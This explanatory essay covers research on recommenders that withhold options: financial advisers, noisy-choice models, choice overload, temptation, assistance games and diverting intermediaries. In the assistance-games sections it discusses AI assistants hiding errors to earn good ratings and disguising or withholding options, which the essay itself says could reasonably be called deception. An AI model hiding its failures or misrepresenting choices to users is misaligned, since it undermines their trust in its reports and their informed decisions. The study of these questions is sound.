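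Being unaware of an option is different from being unsure whether it is available. A chooser who was only unsure could describe the missing actions, so she would approve a continuous range, such as anything from 0 to 0.6, and permit any action in it that turned out to exist. The recommender might still influence where she set the limit, but it could not create a gap in the range she approved.

She may also suspect that there are options she hasn't heard of, without being able to name them. She could then let the recommender propose new ones after it has observed s. If it proposes 0.5, she infers only that it prefers 0.5 to everything on her list. She doesn't realize that it could have proposed 0.49 or 0.51 instead, so she learns less about s than an aware chooser would and accepts some proposals she should refuse. Auster and Pavoni find that, for a given initial list, she still gains on average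 from the added flexibility. But the recommender may reveal less at the start if it can make new proposals later. In the example with β = 0.2, she gains overall only if she already knows of an action within about 0.24 of 0.6.

*Limited Awareness and Financial Intermediation* (Auster and Pavoni, 2022) applies a similar model to investors and financial advisers. It cites surveys of Italian households from 1995 and 1998 in which almost 95% of respondents had heard of checking accounts, but only 65% of potential investors had heard of stocks and about half the sample of mutual funds. The model predicts that advisers will show the least knowledgeable investors few products, mostly extreme ones such as the very safe and the very risky.

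Competition between advisers reduces this withholding, because an investor who meets two of them learns from both and hires the one who revealed more. At intermediate levels of competition, some advisers reveal everything while others still hide many moderate products. When advisers can't tell which investors are well informed, having more well-informed investors in the market leads advisers to reveal more to everyone if serving those investors is profitable, and less if it isn't.

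To test the main prediction, Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian investors about their dealings with advisers between 2007 and 2017, and scored their financial knowledge on 17 questions. Less knowledgeable investors reported receiving fewer and more extreme offers, and they bought products that were on average riskier and harder to sell. The pattern held after controls for wealth, income, education and willingness to take risks. It fits the model, but it may also arise because knowledgeable investors ask about more products or remember more of what an adviser showed them. Self-reports are especially weak for measuring withholding, since an investor can't report a product she never learned about.

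## When does a shorter list leave the chooser better off?

A chooser who sometimes picks the wrong item can gain from a list that leaves that item out, as Alice did in the earlier route example. Her map application had exact information about which mistake she was prone to. Most recommenders lack such information and make their own mistakes, so a shorter list protects the chooser from some errors and exposes her to others.

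### Two imperfect rankings

Song and colleagues describe both kinds of error with the *Mallows model*, a standard model of noisy rankings. It starts from a person's true ranking and makes any other ranking less likely the more pairs of items it puts in the wrong order. If d pairs are in the wrong order, the probability is proportional to

e^(−φd)

where φ measures accuracy. At φ = 0 every ranking is equally likely, and as φ grows the errors disappear. The recommender draws a noisy ranking of the full set and shows the top k items. The chooser draws her own noisy ranking and takes whichever item on the list she ranks highest.

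Suppose a chooser ranks three items, and each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. Choosing from all three on her own, she picks the best item 57% of the time. If she sees only the best and second-best items, she picks the best 67% of the time. If she sees only the best and the third, she picks the best 76% of the time, because she is less likely to confuse items that are further apart in the true ranking.

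A recommender that shares her true ranking and is exactly as accurate as she is raises her chance of ending up with the best item from 57% to 60% by showing her only two items, even though it sometimes leaves out the best one. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) prove in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* that a two-item list improves her chance for any number of items if the two sides are equally accurate but make their errors independently. Their example is a doctor who chooses a diagnostic label from a shortlist. The algorithm draws on large amounts of data and the doctor on conversations with the patient, so they tend to make different mistakes.

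The chooser's judgement can help or hurt, compared with taking the recommender's first choice. In the three-item example, she corrects a wrong first choice 20% of the time and overrules a correct one 17% of the time. The proof pairs each correction with a mistaken overruling by swapping the best item with the one the recommender wrongly put first, in both rankings. With a list of two, the swap removes exactly one wrongly ordered pair from the recommender's ranking and adds at least one to the chooser's. If both sides are equally accurate, each correction is therefore at least as likely as the mistake paired with it, and some are more likely.

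The chooser's accuracy matters more than the recommender's. Suppose she finds the best item 57% of the time alone and the recommender finds it 51% of the time. Together they find it 57.3% of the time, so even a less accurate recommender helps her slightly. If their accuracies are swapped, together they find it 55.8% of the time. That is better than her own 51%, but she would do better still if the recommender showed her only its first choice, which is the best item 57% of the time.

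These gains also require her to form her own opinion. Donahue and colleagues consider a chooser who treats the recommender's order as the truth and then makes random errors around it. She adds noise but no information, and in the example her chance of getting the best item falls to 48%. They prove that such a chooser always does worse than the recommender's first choice, regardless of how accurate either of them is or how many items the recommender shows, as long as it leaves at least one out. In their simulations with five items, people who are only partly swayed by the order can still gain if the order's influence is weak or the list is short.

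### Which disagreements help?

Song and colleagues extend this model to recommenders whose true ranking differs from the chooser's. The table shows the results for the three-item example when the chooser values only her favourite item. Item 1 is her favourite and item 3 her least favourite, and the recommender is as noisy as before.

| Recommender's true ranking | Chance that the chooser gets item 1 |
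|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 63% |
| 1, 2, 3 (same as hers) | 60% |
| No recommender | 57% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 53% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 49% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 31% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30% |

The chooser does best with a recommender that values items 2 and 3 differently than she does, because it less often shows her item 2, the one she is most likely to choose by mistake.

The main theorem compares two recommenders that are identical except that one reverses a single pair of items, demoting the one the chooser prefers. She ends up with the demoted item less often and every other item at least as often, because the item that replaces it on the list is easier for her to turn down. She gains if both items in the pair are among those she values least, since her choices shift towards items that are worth more to her, but she loses if the demoted item is her favourite.

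Applying this repeatedly gives the best possible recommender for someone who values only one item. It ranks that item first, then the others from her least favourite to her second favourite, so the rest of the list contains items she is unlikely to choose by mistake. The worst recommender puts her favourite last and keeps the others in her own order, so the list tends to contain the items she is most likely to choose by mistake.

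This result takes the length of the list as fixed. If a recommender could identify the chooser's favourite item with certainty, it could show that item alone, and she could not pick a worse one. Showing two items makes sense when the prediction is uncertain, because the second slot gives her favourite another chance to appear.

The result also depends on the other items having little value. Suppose item 1 is worth 1 to the chooser, item 3 is worth nothing, and item 2 is worth something in between. A recommender that reverses items 2 and 3 makes her more likely to get item 1 but, if she misses it, less likely to get item 2. In the example, the reversal helps her only if item 2 is worth less than 0.29. That limit rises to 0.81 for a chooser who finds the best item 90% of the time on her own, and falls to 0.04 for one who finds it 37% of the time, barely better than a random pick.

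Song and colleagues find the same pattern with more items. Misalignment tends to help if one item is far more valuable than the rest, the chooser is reasonably accurate, and the reversed items are far apart in her ranking. It hurts if the reversed items are both near the top or her choices are very noisy. They suggest that designers should worry less about alignment where people know their own preferences poorly. But people who choose almost at random gain very little from a more distinct set of options, so they are better off with a recommender that shares their ranking, unless the items that a misaligned recommender demotes are nearly worthless to them.

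The theorem also doesn't justify using a recommender that is paid to promote a product. Such a recommender disagrees with the chooser about which item should come first, and demoting her favourite always leaves her worse off than an aligned recommender would. Disagreement helps her only when it concerns items she shouldn't pick anyway.

### One list for people with different tastes

A single recommender often serves many people, and a list that removes one person's likely mistake may remove another's favourite. Song and colleagues consider two goals: maximizing average utility across all users, and uplift, which means that every type of user gains from the recommender.

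Varying the list at random cannot raise the average above what the best single list achieves, because the result is a weighted average of what each possible list would achieve. Finding the best list is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But a standard solver took less than three minutes on all of Song and colleagues' test cases, the largest of which had 20 items and 720 types of user.

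The list that is best on average can leave some people with nothing. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, that list suits the majority, and the minority would be better off choosing alone. Song and colleagues prove that some randomness can solve this problem. In their example, three types of user each value a different item, and the recommender can show only two.

This numerical example assumes that there are 20 items, the three types of user are equally common, and users know their tastes so poorly that they choose almost at random. The table shows how likely each type is to end up with her favourite item. In the third row, the recommender's list varies according to the Mallows model, in which each pair in the wrong order halves the probability of a ranking.

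| What the recommender shows | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Always the favourites of types 1 and 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Two items, chosen with some randomness | 38% | 28% | 16% | 27% |
| Always all three favourites | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Randomness lowers the average from 33% to 27%, but every type now does better than it would alone. The last row shows that adding a third place to the list would also achieve this, without lowering the average. Song and colleagues prove that when each user values only one item, always showing everybody's favourites and nothing else benefits every type, as long as at least one item is left out. Randomness therefore helps here because the list is too short to include everybody's favourites.

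Song and colleagues also tested fixed lists on a data set of about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi. They kept five kinds of sushi, gave each person's favourite a value of 4 and her least favourite 0, and had the recommender show three. One list maximized average utility, another maximized the number of people who gained, and a third used the most common ranking, which only 2.5% of people held. The list that maximized average utility helped substantially fewer people than the other two at most levels of choosers' accuracy. Beyond a certain level, all three lists helped fewer people as accuracy rose, because accurate choosers make fewer mistakes for a list to prevent but still lose the options it leaves out.

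Song and colleagues took the tastes in this exercise from real people's rankings. They could not tell an unusual taste from a careless answer in the data, so they treated every ranking as correct and added errors by computer. They also assumed that everyone is equally picky, so in their model a person who would happily eat anything loses as much from a missing favourite as someone who likes only one kind.

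### An experiment with a wildfire game

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a shorter list helps real people. Each of 1,600 participants recruited online played ten rounds of a game about stopping a fire in a forest, shown as a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player picked one burning tile to put out, and the fire then spread at random to some neighbouring tiles. The player's score was the number of healthy tiles left when the fire was out.

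The researchers trained an AI agent on the game, and it scored every burning tile at each step. The player could choose only tiles whose scores were close enough to the best one, and the system greyed out the rest. A setting between 0 and 1, which the researchers varied between rounds, controlled how close a score had to be. At 0 the player could almost always choose only the top-scoring tile, and at 1 she could choose any burning tile. The length of the list also varied within a round, because more tiles stayed available when their scores were similar than when one tile scored far above the rest.

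At the best setting, about 0.1, players did 29.65% better than players who chose freely, as measured by a penalty for every tile that caught fire. They also did 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone, a small but statistically significant difference.

Most of the benefit came from the agent. The two figures together imply that letting it play the whole game would have reduced the penalty by about 28%, so the players' own judgement added only a little. The researchers also seem to have picked the best setting from the same games in which they measured its effect, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage. Still, free choice was far from the best setting, and giving players a limited choice was at least as good as giving them none.

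The game suits a shortlist unusually well because everyone has the same goal, the score measures success exactly, and the agent is much better than the players. A shopper has her own goal, and a recommender may know much less about it than she does. Straitouri and colleagues describe the game as a toy and call for studies of real tasks, which would be expensive to run at this scale.

### Do long lists put people off?

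A shorter list may also help people who would make no mistakes, if a long one discourages them from choosing at all. The best-known evidence for this *choice overload* comes from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set up a tasting table in an upmarket grocery store, with 24 jams at some times and six at others. Shoppers who came to the table received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. According to Collins in *Not the jam study again*, 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one, according to Chou in *The Paradox of Choice*. This means that about 2% of all passing shoppers bought jam when 24 were on display, compared with 12% when there were six.

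The jam experiment did not strictly withhold options, because the coupon was valid for every jam of the brand, including those missing from the small table. It also measured sales, and a shopper who buys no jam is worse off only if she would have enjoyed a jar more than the money. Iyengar and Lepper's experiment with chocolates comes closer to measuring welfare. Participants who chose from a large selection were less satisfied with their chocolate than those who chose from a small one, and fewer of them took a box of chocolates as payment instead of cash (12% compared with 48%). A study of retirement plans by Iyengar, Wei Jiang and Gur Huberman (2004) found that people put off joining when their plan offered more funds. This delay is easier to count as a loss, because it cost them considerable financial benefits.

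Other researchers often failed to find the effect. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants. On average, the number of options made almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied widely, but the experiments that found more options hurt and those that found they helped roughly cancelled out.

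A 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain the variation. They found that a large selection is more likely to cause overload under four conditions:

- The options are hard to compare, for instance because none is clearly better than the rest.
- The task is difficult, for instance because time is short.
- The chooser is unsure what she likes.
- She wants to decide with as little effort as possible.

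The overall effect of a larger selection was significant once these conditions were taken into account. Three of the four conditions also make mistakes more likely in the models above, because a chooser ranks options less accurately when she is rushed, unsure of her tastes or comparing similar options. Overload and noisy choice may therefore both be reasons to shorten lists in the same situations.

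Collins argues that the jam story should be retired or heavily qualified in light of later research. The evidence supports heavily qualifying it more than retiring it. It gives no reason to expect that cutting a list from 24 items to six will help people in general, but it suggests that a cut can help unsure or hurried shoppers choosing among many similar products.

Length may matter in recommendation lists. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* (Long, Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies these lists. In its summary of the research, UCLA Anderson Review warns online retailers against recommending more products merely because displaying them costs little, and advises them to test which number brings the largest profit. The most profitable length need not be the best one for the shopper. A list may sell more because it spares her effort, or because it leaves out a cheaper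 product she would have bought.

### When to recommend nothing

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, argue that a recommender should sometimes offer an empty list and leave people to choose for themselves. They consider recommendations of places to go, where a bad suggestion wastes time and money. They propose two rules. Under the first, the recommender suggests a place only if the person's enjoyment is likely enough to outweigh the time and money the trip takes. Under the second, it suggests a place only if her expected regret is low, where regret is how much better off she would have been at the best place she could have gone to than at the one suggested.

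Suppose a diner would get an average of 8 units of enjoyment from a restaurant across town and 5 from a nearby café, with a standard deviation of 4 for each. The trip subtracts 5 units from the restaurant's value and 1 from the café's. A recommender that considered only enjoyment would suggest the restaurant. But the restaurant has a 77% chance of being worth the trip and the café an 84% chance, so a recommender that required at least 80% would withhold the restaurant and suggest the café.

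The café also does better under the second rule, with an expected regret of 1.8 compared with 2.8 for the restaurant. The café's regret isn't zero because the restaurant sometimes turns out better. Uğurel and Yabe describe the rule as a comparison with what the person would have chosen herself, but their formula compares the suggestion with the best option in the full set, judged with hindsight. Nobody choosing alone could meet that standard, so a strict version of the rule could withhold suggestions that are better than anything she would have found.

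### Temptation

An option can also harm a chooser who never picks it. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer give each option two values: u(x), which reflects the chooser's considered judgement, and v(x), which measures how tempting it is. The value of a menu M to her is

V(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can each be any item in M. She picks the item with the highest sum of u and v. Her payoff is the u of that item, minus the effort of resisting the most tempting item on the menu.

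In the earlier example of a dieter and a dessert list, suppose fruit has a u of 6 and no temptation, and cake has a u of 2 and a temptation of 3. If the menu offers only fruit, she gets 6. If it offers both, she still picks fruit, because 6 is more than 2 + 3, but resisting the cake takes away 3 and leaves her with 3. If the cake's temptation were 5, she would order it and get 2. Removing the cake helps her in both cases, although it changes what she eats only in the second.

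In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a platform user whose preferences are inconsistent, like those of Shirali's music listener. Impulse can keep her on the platform after she would rather have left, so a long visit can mean either that she values the content or that she finds it hard to stop. Withholding the content that is hardest to stop watching could shorten her visits and leave her better off. A recommender that learns only from viewing time would tend to promote that content instead. Uğurel and Yabe cite research by Anwar and Hardt that also finds that recommenders risk steering people towards options that engage them but leave them dissatisfied.

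Temptation is an easy excuse for withholding options, because the chooser's behaviour cannot refute it. If a dieter picks cake, the recommender's designers can say that she gave in, and if she picks fruit, they can say that resisting was hard. What she asks for in advance is better evidence of whether she wants the cake hidden. The designers have a reason to hide it if she asks for a menu without cake, but not if she asks for the full menu.

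### Likely mistakes or best options?

Whether a shorter list helps a noisy chooser depends on what the recommender removes. A simple formula makes this precise. Suppose she picks a certain option with probability p and it is worth u to her, and let V be the average value of what she gets from the whole list. Suppose also that if the option disappears, the people who would have picked it divide among the remaining options in proportion to their popularity. Removing it then changes her average result by

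p(V − u)/(1 − p)

Withholding an option leaves the chooser better off if the option is worth less than what she gets from the list on average, and worse off if it is worth more. The effect is larger the more often she would have picked that option.

The estate agent's client values flats A, B and C at 10, 7 and 3. If she finds flats hard to compare and picks A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%, she gets an average value of 7.7.

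| Flat removed | Her average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7 |
| C | 8.9 |
| B | 8.0 |
| A | 5.4 |

An agent that wants her to do well would start by removing C. Flat B would then be further below her average, so the agent would remove B too and show her only A. It would stop earlier if it were unsure which flat she liked best. A self-interested agent, which earns most from C, would remove A and B. It could truthfully say that a list of one flat made her choice easier and that she could no longer pick the wrong one, but she would get 3 instead of 7.7.

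To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to know what the missing options were worth to the chooser and how often she would have picked them. An observer can measure both in the wildfire game, because the score shows how good each decision was and some players could choose any burning tile. Sales figures don't provide this information, so although more people in the jam study bought from the smaller display, we can't tell whether its six jams included the one they would have liked best.

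## Why would a recommender that shares the chooser's goals hide options?

A recommender that shares the chooser's goals and knows her values can show her only her favourite, as the aligned estate agent did with flat A, and she loses nothing. If it doesn't know her values, it may still do better for her by hiding some options than by showing them all. It might hide options to pass on what it knows, to find out what she wants, or to keep her from making a mistake.

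### Assistance games

Computer scientists study this situation with *assistance games*, in which a human and a machine receive the same payoff but only the human knows what that payoff depends on. The machine has to learn her preferences from what she does.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

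Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. Because they share the payoff, she has a reason to teach the robot her preferences, and it has a reason to learn them.

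Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games also remove the incentive to deceive. An assistant trained on people's ratings can gain by fooling the raters, but in an assistance game its reward depends on what the person really wants. The researchers trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it the design, and participants needed significantly fewer actions with its help. In their model both players can see every block, so the experiment did not test whether an assistant would hide anything.

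### What counts as interference?

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a recommender that shares the chooser's goals would ever reduce what she sees. It studies games where each party sees only part of the situation. This is common, for example when an AI assistant searches the web and returns only a summary.

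They call one observation *less informative* than another if anyone who had the second could produce the first from it, perhaps by adding random noise, but not the other way round. A list without its last three entries is less informative than the complete list, because anyone with the complete list could delete them. An action *interferes* with the chooser's observations if the recommender could have given her a more informative observation with the same effect on the world and on immediate payoffs. Withholding an option therefore counts as interference if showing it would have changed only what she knew.

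Sharing the chooser's goals often leads a recommender to reveal more. Suppose the recommender tries to install a program on a remote machine that logs errors only if the recommender turns the log on, and the installation works half the time. If the chooser then runs an experiment, she gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, she expects to lose 0.5 by running the experiment, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and gains 0.5 on average. The recommender therefore turns the log on, even though the log may reveal its failure. A system trained to earn good ratings may hide the error instead.

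Emmons and colleagues prove that if the recommender knows nothing that the chooser doesn't, at least one optimal pair of strategies involves no interference. The proof resembles the earlier argument about removing options, since the chooser can always ignore extra information.

### Hiding options to pass on information

The recommender may have to hide options if it has useful information that it can't give the chooser directly. In one example, the chooser wants to install CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics processors, from a list of ten versions. She can see which versions are available, but only the recommender has information about which ones are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If it removes the incompatible ones, she can install any version that is left. With the full list she would have to guess,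 and in the formal version of the example a guess works about 53% of the time.

Each removal is interference, because she would learn more about what is available from the full list. But if she knows the recommender's rule, she learns from the short list that everything on it is compatible, which she could not learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for whole strategies as well as for single actions. They prove that there is always a best pair of strategies that avoids interference in this broader sense. The chooser would benefit even if she didn't know the rule, because any version on the short list would work.

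Hiding options has a downside if the chooser also knows something the recommender doesn't. Emmons and colleagues simulate this with five products. Each product is worth the sum of two attributes, which are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chooser sees only the first attribute, and the recommender sees the second attribute of some or all of the products. The table gives the average payoff when the recommender sees the second attribute of all five products and hides those that score lowest on it.

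| Products hidden | Chooser who takes the best product she sees | Chooser who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

A careful chooser does best when the recommender hides two or three products. If it hides more, it is too likely to remove the one that scores highest on the attribute she sees. A chooser who picks at random does best when the recommender leaves only one product. If the two sides could pool their information and take the best of the five products, their payoff would average 1.48, so hiding products is an imperfect substitute for sharing information. In the simulations, a recommender with no private information lowers the payoff with every product it hides, and one that knows more has reason to hide more.

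### Hiding options to learn what she wants

The recommender may also interfere because the chooser knows something it needs to learn. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, she has to pick one of two computers, called nodes, to run a job. Some nodes are optimized for graphics processors (GPUs) and others for ordinary processors (CPUs), which are made by either AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about whether she gets GPU or CPU and a little about whether she gets AMD or Intel, but the recommender doesn't know which she prefers in either case. Later it will have to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her.

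Suppose both nodes on offer are CPU nodes, one AMD and one Intel. If the chooser sees them as they are, she picks her favourite brand, which is worth 1, but the recommender learns nothing about whether she prefers GPUs. Its later choice is worth 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that choice has an expected value of 5, and the expected total is 6.

Suppose the recommender makes one of the CPU nodes look like a GPU node. She picks according to her stronger preference, and the recommender learns what it needs to know. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average, but the later choice is certain to be right, which adds 10 for a total of 10.5. If the recommender could already guess her preference with probability p, showing her the truth would be worth 1 + 10p, so the disguise would be worthwhile only if p were below 95%.

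In this example the recommender misrepresents a node but doesn't withhold any. A small change to the example gives it the same reason to withhold one. Suppose there are three nodes: an all-purpose node worth 3 to everyone, and a GPU node and a CPU node, each worth 2 to a chooser who prefers that type and 0 to one who doesn't. The recommender's later choice is again worth 10 if it is right.

| | Value now | Expected value later | Total |
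|---|---|---|---|
| All three shown, and she picks her favourite | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| All-purpose node hidden | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| All three shown, and she picks in order to teach | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| All three shown, and she states her preference | 3 | 10 | 13 |

If the recommender shows all three nodes, it learns nothing about whether the chooser prefers GPUs or CPUs, because everyone picks the all-purpose node. Hiding that node lowers her payoff by 1 now but raises it by 5 later if she comes back and the recommender chooses for her. If the chance of that is less than one in five, the recommender should show her all three nodes.

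### When this reason to hide disappears

The recommender has no need to hide the all-purpose node from a chooser who thinks ahead, because she can take the GPU node instead, just as the person making office supplies gave up a little value to teach the robot. This follows from the result about recommenders without private information, which assumes that the chooser makes the best response to the recommender's strategy. The recommender has a reason to hide the node only if the chooser acts *naively*, which here means picking whatever is best for her at that moment.

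Teaching is harder in the original example with two CPU nodes. She would need a code, such as picking the first node to mean that she prefers GPUs and the second to mean CPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she and the recommender would have to agree on the code beforehand. Developing one through repeated interaction may also be impractical. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who start without a common language. The researchers prove that no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63% of what the best joint strategy would achieve, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

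The reason to hide also disappears if the chooser has no private information, since the recommender then has nothing to learn from her.

The simplest solution is to let the recommender and the chooser communicate. In the example with three nodes, a chooser who can say that she prefers GPUs gets the all-purpose node now and the right node later, which is better than anything hiding can achieve. Emmons and colleagues prove that if each side can send the other unlimited messages, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the recommender hides nothing and the chooser picks what she likes. Messages have to go both ways because a recommender that can only send them no longer needs to shorten the list of CUDA versions, but still can't find out whether the chooser prefers GPUs.

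Emmons and colleagues argue that asking the chooser every time would be cumbersome when the recommender has many decisions to make. This defence is stronger when answering takes more effort. In the example with three nodes, hiding is better than asking only if the effort of answering exceeds 1.

### Hiding information from someone who makes mistakes

A shorter list can help a noisy chooser, and Emmons and colleagues show that a less detailed description can too. Suppose she has to pick one of two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual tells her which setting is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. She chooses between them with some randomness, and the probability that she picks an option with expected value u is proportional to

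e^(βu)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1 and she reads the manual, she picks the right setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. If she reads the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time.

| β | Average payoff with the full manual | Average payoff with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
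| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The summary is better only if β is above about 0.77, so only the more careful choosers benefit from knowing less. A careless chooser makes many mistakes even when a lot is at stake, and learning that the better setting is worth 7 helps her avoid the worst ones. A more careful chooser rarely makes those mistakes, but she becomes careless when she reads in the manual that the difference is small. The summary and the manual are equally good for a chooser who never errs.

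The result comes from the assumption that people make more mistakes when they know that less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as long and easy to misread, but its length plays no part in the calculation, so the result is weak evidence that real users do better with summaries.

Hiding information for this reason benefits her at once, whereas hiding it to learn her preferences means she makes a worse choice now for better service later. This reason can also apply when she and the recommender know the same things. The recommender no longer has a reason to hide the node once it has learned what she wants, but it has a reason to hide the manual for as long as she keeps making this kind of mistake.

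### What can an observer conclude?

A recommender that shares the chooser's goals may still not show her every option. In the example with three nodes, such a recommender hides the best node, much as a self-interested estate agent hides flat A. Discovering that a recommender has hidden the chooser's favourite option therefore doesn't prove that it has goals of its own.

Experiments with robots also suggest that we can tell little about a system's intent from how it draws out a person's preferences. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) programmed robots to steer people towards situations where different goals call for different next moves. The robots didn't hide options. The method helped a robot cooking with a person work out earlier which meal its partner was making. It also helped a robot playing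 hide-and-seek against a person catch its opponent sooner.

The recommender's later behavior is more informative. If it hides options to learn, its later choices should improve, and it should hide less as it becomes more certain. A recommender with goals of its own may hide more as it learns more, as in the earlier example on the line. Learning is also a weaker excuse for hiding options if the chooser could easily have stated her preference. These signs are not conclusive, because an aligned recommender may keep leaving out options to save her the effort of reading about them.

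Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a chooser who knows the recommender's strategy can still form beliefs that are right on average, though less certain. Real users seldom know the strategy. A user who hadn't been told about the disguised node would wrongly believe that a GPU node was available, and could reasonably call that deception even though it was for her benefit.

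### What the model leaves out

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that assistance games usually assume that the human knows her own preferences and that both sides start with the same idea of what those preferences might be. If she is unsure what she likes, the recommender may infer the wrong preferences when she chooses from a shortened list.

The recommender also has to understand how she chooses. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a human and a robot do worse when the robot wrongly assumes she is teaching it than when she is teaching and the robot doesn't expect it. In the office-supplies example with θ = 0.49, they get 46.9 in the first case and 51 in the second. This suggests that a recommender that doesn't know whether she is teaching should take her choices at face value.

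Other people can also change the results. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider a robot that serves several people with different preferences. Each person may have a reason to mislead the robot, even though this means picking something she likes less. Even honest help can backfire when there is an opponent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games between an attacker and a defender in which an AI helps the defender by revealing part of what it knows, but not by revealing everything. In other games, an informed AI that shares the defender's goals leaves her worse off, because the attacker anticipates its messages and changes his behaviour.

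A more basic objection is that a chooser may value seeing her options for its own sake. She may want to make the decision herself, or resent being tested. In Emmons and colleagues' model, the payoff depends on the state of the world, both sides' actions and her preferences, but not on what she sees. Hiding the all-purpose node therefore lowers her payoff only by the 1 she loses by taking another node. If seeing all three nodes were worth more than 4 to her, hiding one would leave her worse off despite the better service later.

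The model could include this by making her payoff depend on what the recommender shows her. But showing and hiding the node would then affect her immediate payoff differently, so hiding it would no longer meet the definition of interference. The recommender would also need to know how much she minds, which it can't learn by watching her choose between nodes.

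## Do recommenders with a stake of their own withhold good options in practice?

Many recommenders have a stake because somebody other than the chooser pays them. In the United States, home sellers have traditionally paid the agent who brings the buyer. A company that runs a retirement plan may also sell investment funds and want savers to buy them. Magazines and search engines earn money from advertisers, supermarkets from impulse purchases, and free video services from the time people spend watching. A recommender with a stake may still hide nothing, because a reputation for good advice is also worth money, and economists have modelled when the stake outweighs the reputation.

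### Sending people the long way round

*Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) studies a recommender that may send people to the wrong shop first. Its examples include supermarkets that keep milk at the back and malls whose escalators make people walk past more shops.

The model has two shops. Each chooser prefers one but can't tell in advance which. The recommender can, and it earns money from every visit to either shop. With probability q, it sends her to her favourite first. Otherwise it sends her to the other one, and she has to make a second trip to reach her favourite. Each visit takes effort, but people who find visits easy go to both shops anyway.

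Suppose people value their favourite shop at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and the effort of a visit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The recommender earns 1 from a visit to the favourite and 3 from a visit to the other shop. If it always sends people to their favourite first, 80% of them use it, and it earns an average of 1.4 per person, counting those who don't use it. If it sends them to a random shop first, only 60% use it, but each user makes more visits on average, and it earns 1.8 per person. People's average welfare falls from 0.34 to 0.28. The recommender cannot gain by sending people to their favourite first less than half the time, because they would then do the opposite of what it recommended.

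More generally, let h and l be the values of the favourite and the other shop, and let r₁ and r₂ be what the recommender earns from a visit to each. F(c) is the share of people whose effort per visit is at most c, and f is the corresponding density. The recommender gains by diverting at least a few people if

r₂[F(h) − F(l)] > r₁(h − l)f(h)

The left side of the condition is the revenue from people who would otherwise have skipped the less suitable shop. The right side is the revenue lost from people who barely found the recommender worth using and now stay away. If effort is evenly spread, as in the example, the condition reduces to r₂ > r₁, so the recommender diverts people whenever the less suitable shop pays better. Hagiu and Jullien argue that this is common, because popular shops attract visitors and can therefore bargain for low rents.

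The recommender may also be inaccurate even when accuracy would earn it more. Suppose the favourite pays it 3 and the other shop pays it 1. The recommender does best by always sending people to their favourite, which earns it 2.6. But once people have decided to rely on it, it can earn more from them by diverting some. People who can't observe its accuracy expect this, and Hagiu and Jullien note that no accuracy above 1/2 can then last. The recommender's revenue falls to 2.2, so it would do better to commit publicly to a level of accuracy, which their model assumes it can do.

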